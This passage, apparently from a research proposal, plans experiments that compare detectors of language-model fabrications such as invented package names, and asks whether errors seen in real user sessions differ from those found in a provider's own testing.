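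The experimenters would then compare four detectors on the same answers: semantic entropy, recurrence alone, an existence check alone, and recurrence with an existence check. People who didn't know how often each answer had appeared would verify a sample of common and rare ones. For packages, the experimenters could also add some of the invented names to a registry halfway through, to test whether creation dates exposed them. They would use a private copy of the registry to avoid putting real programmers at risk.

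The most useful test would compare two rankings of fabrications by how many of the second group's fabrications disappear if someone corrects the top 100 in each. The first ranking would use all of the first group's sessions. The other would use the same number of sessions but only one wording per task, as a company could do in its own tests. If the first ranking covers many more of the second group's fabrications, answers to real users contain information that ordinary testing misses. If the two do equally well, a provider could find the most widespread fabrications by questioning its own model, without collecting anything from its users.
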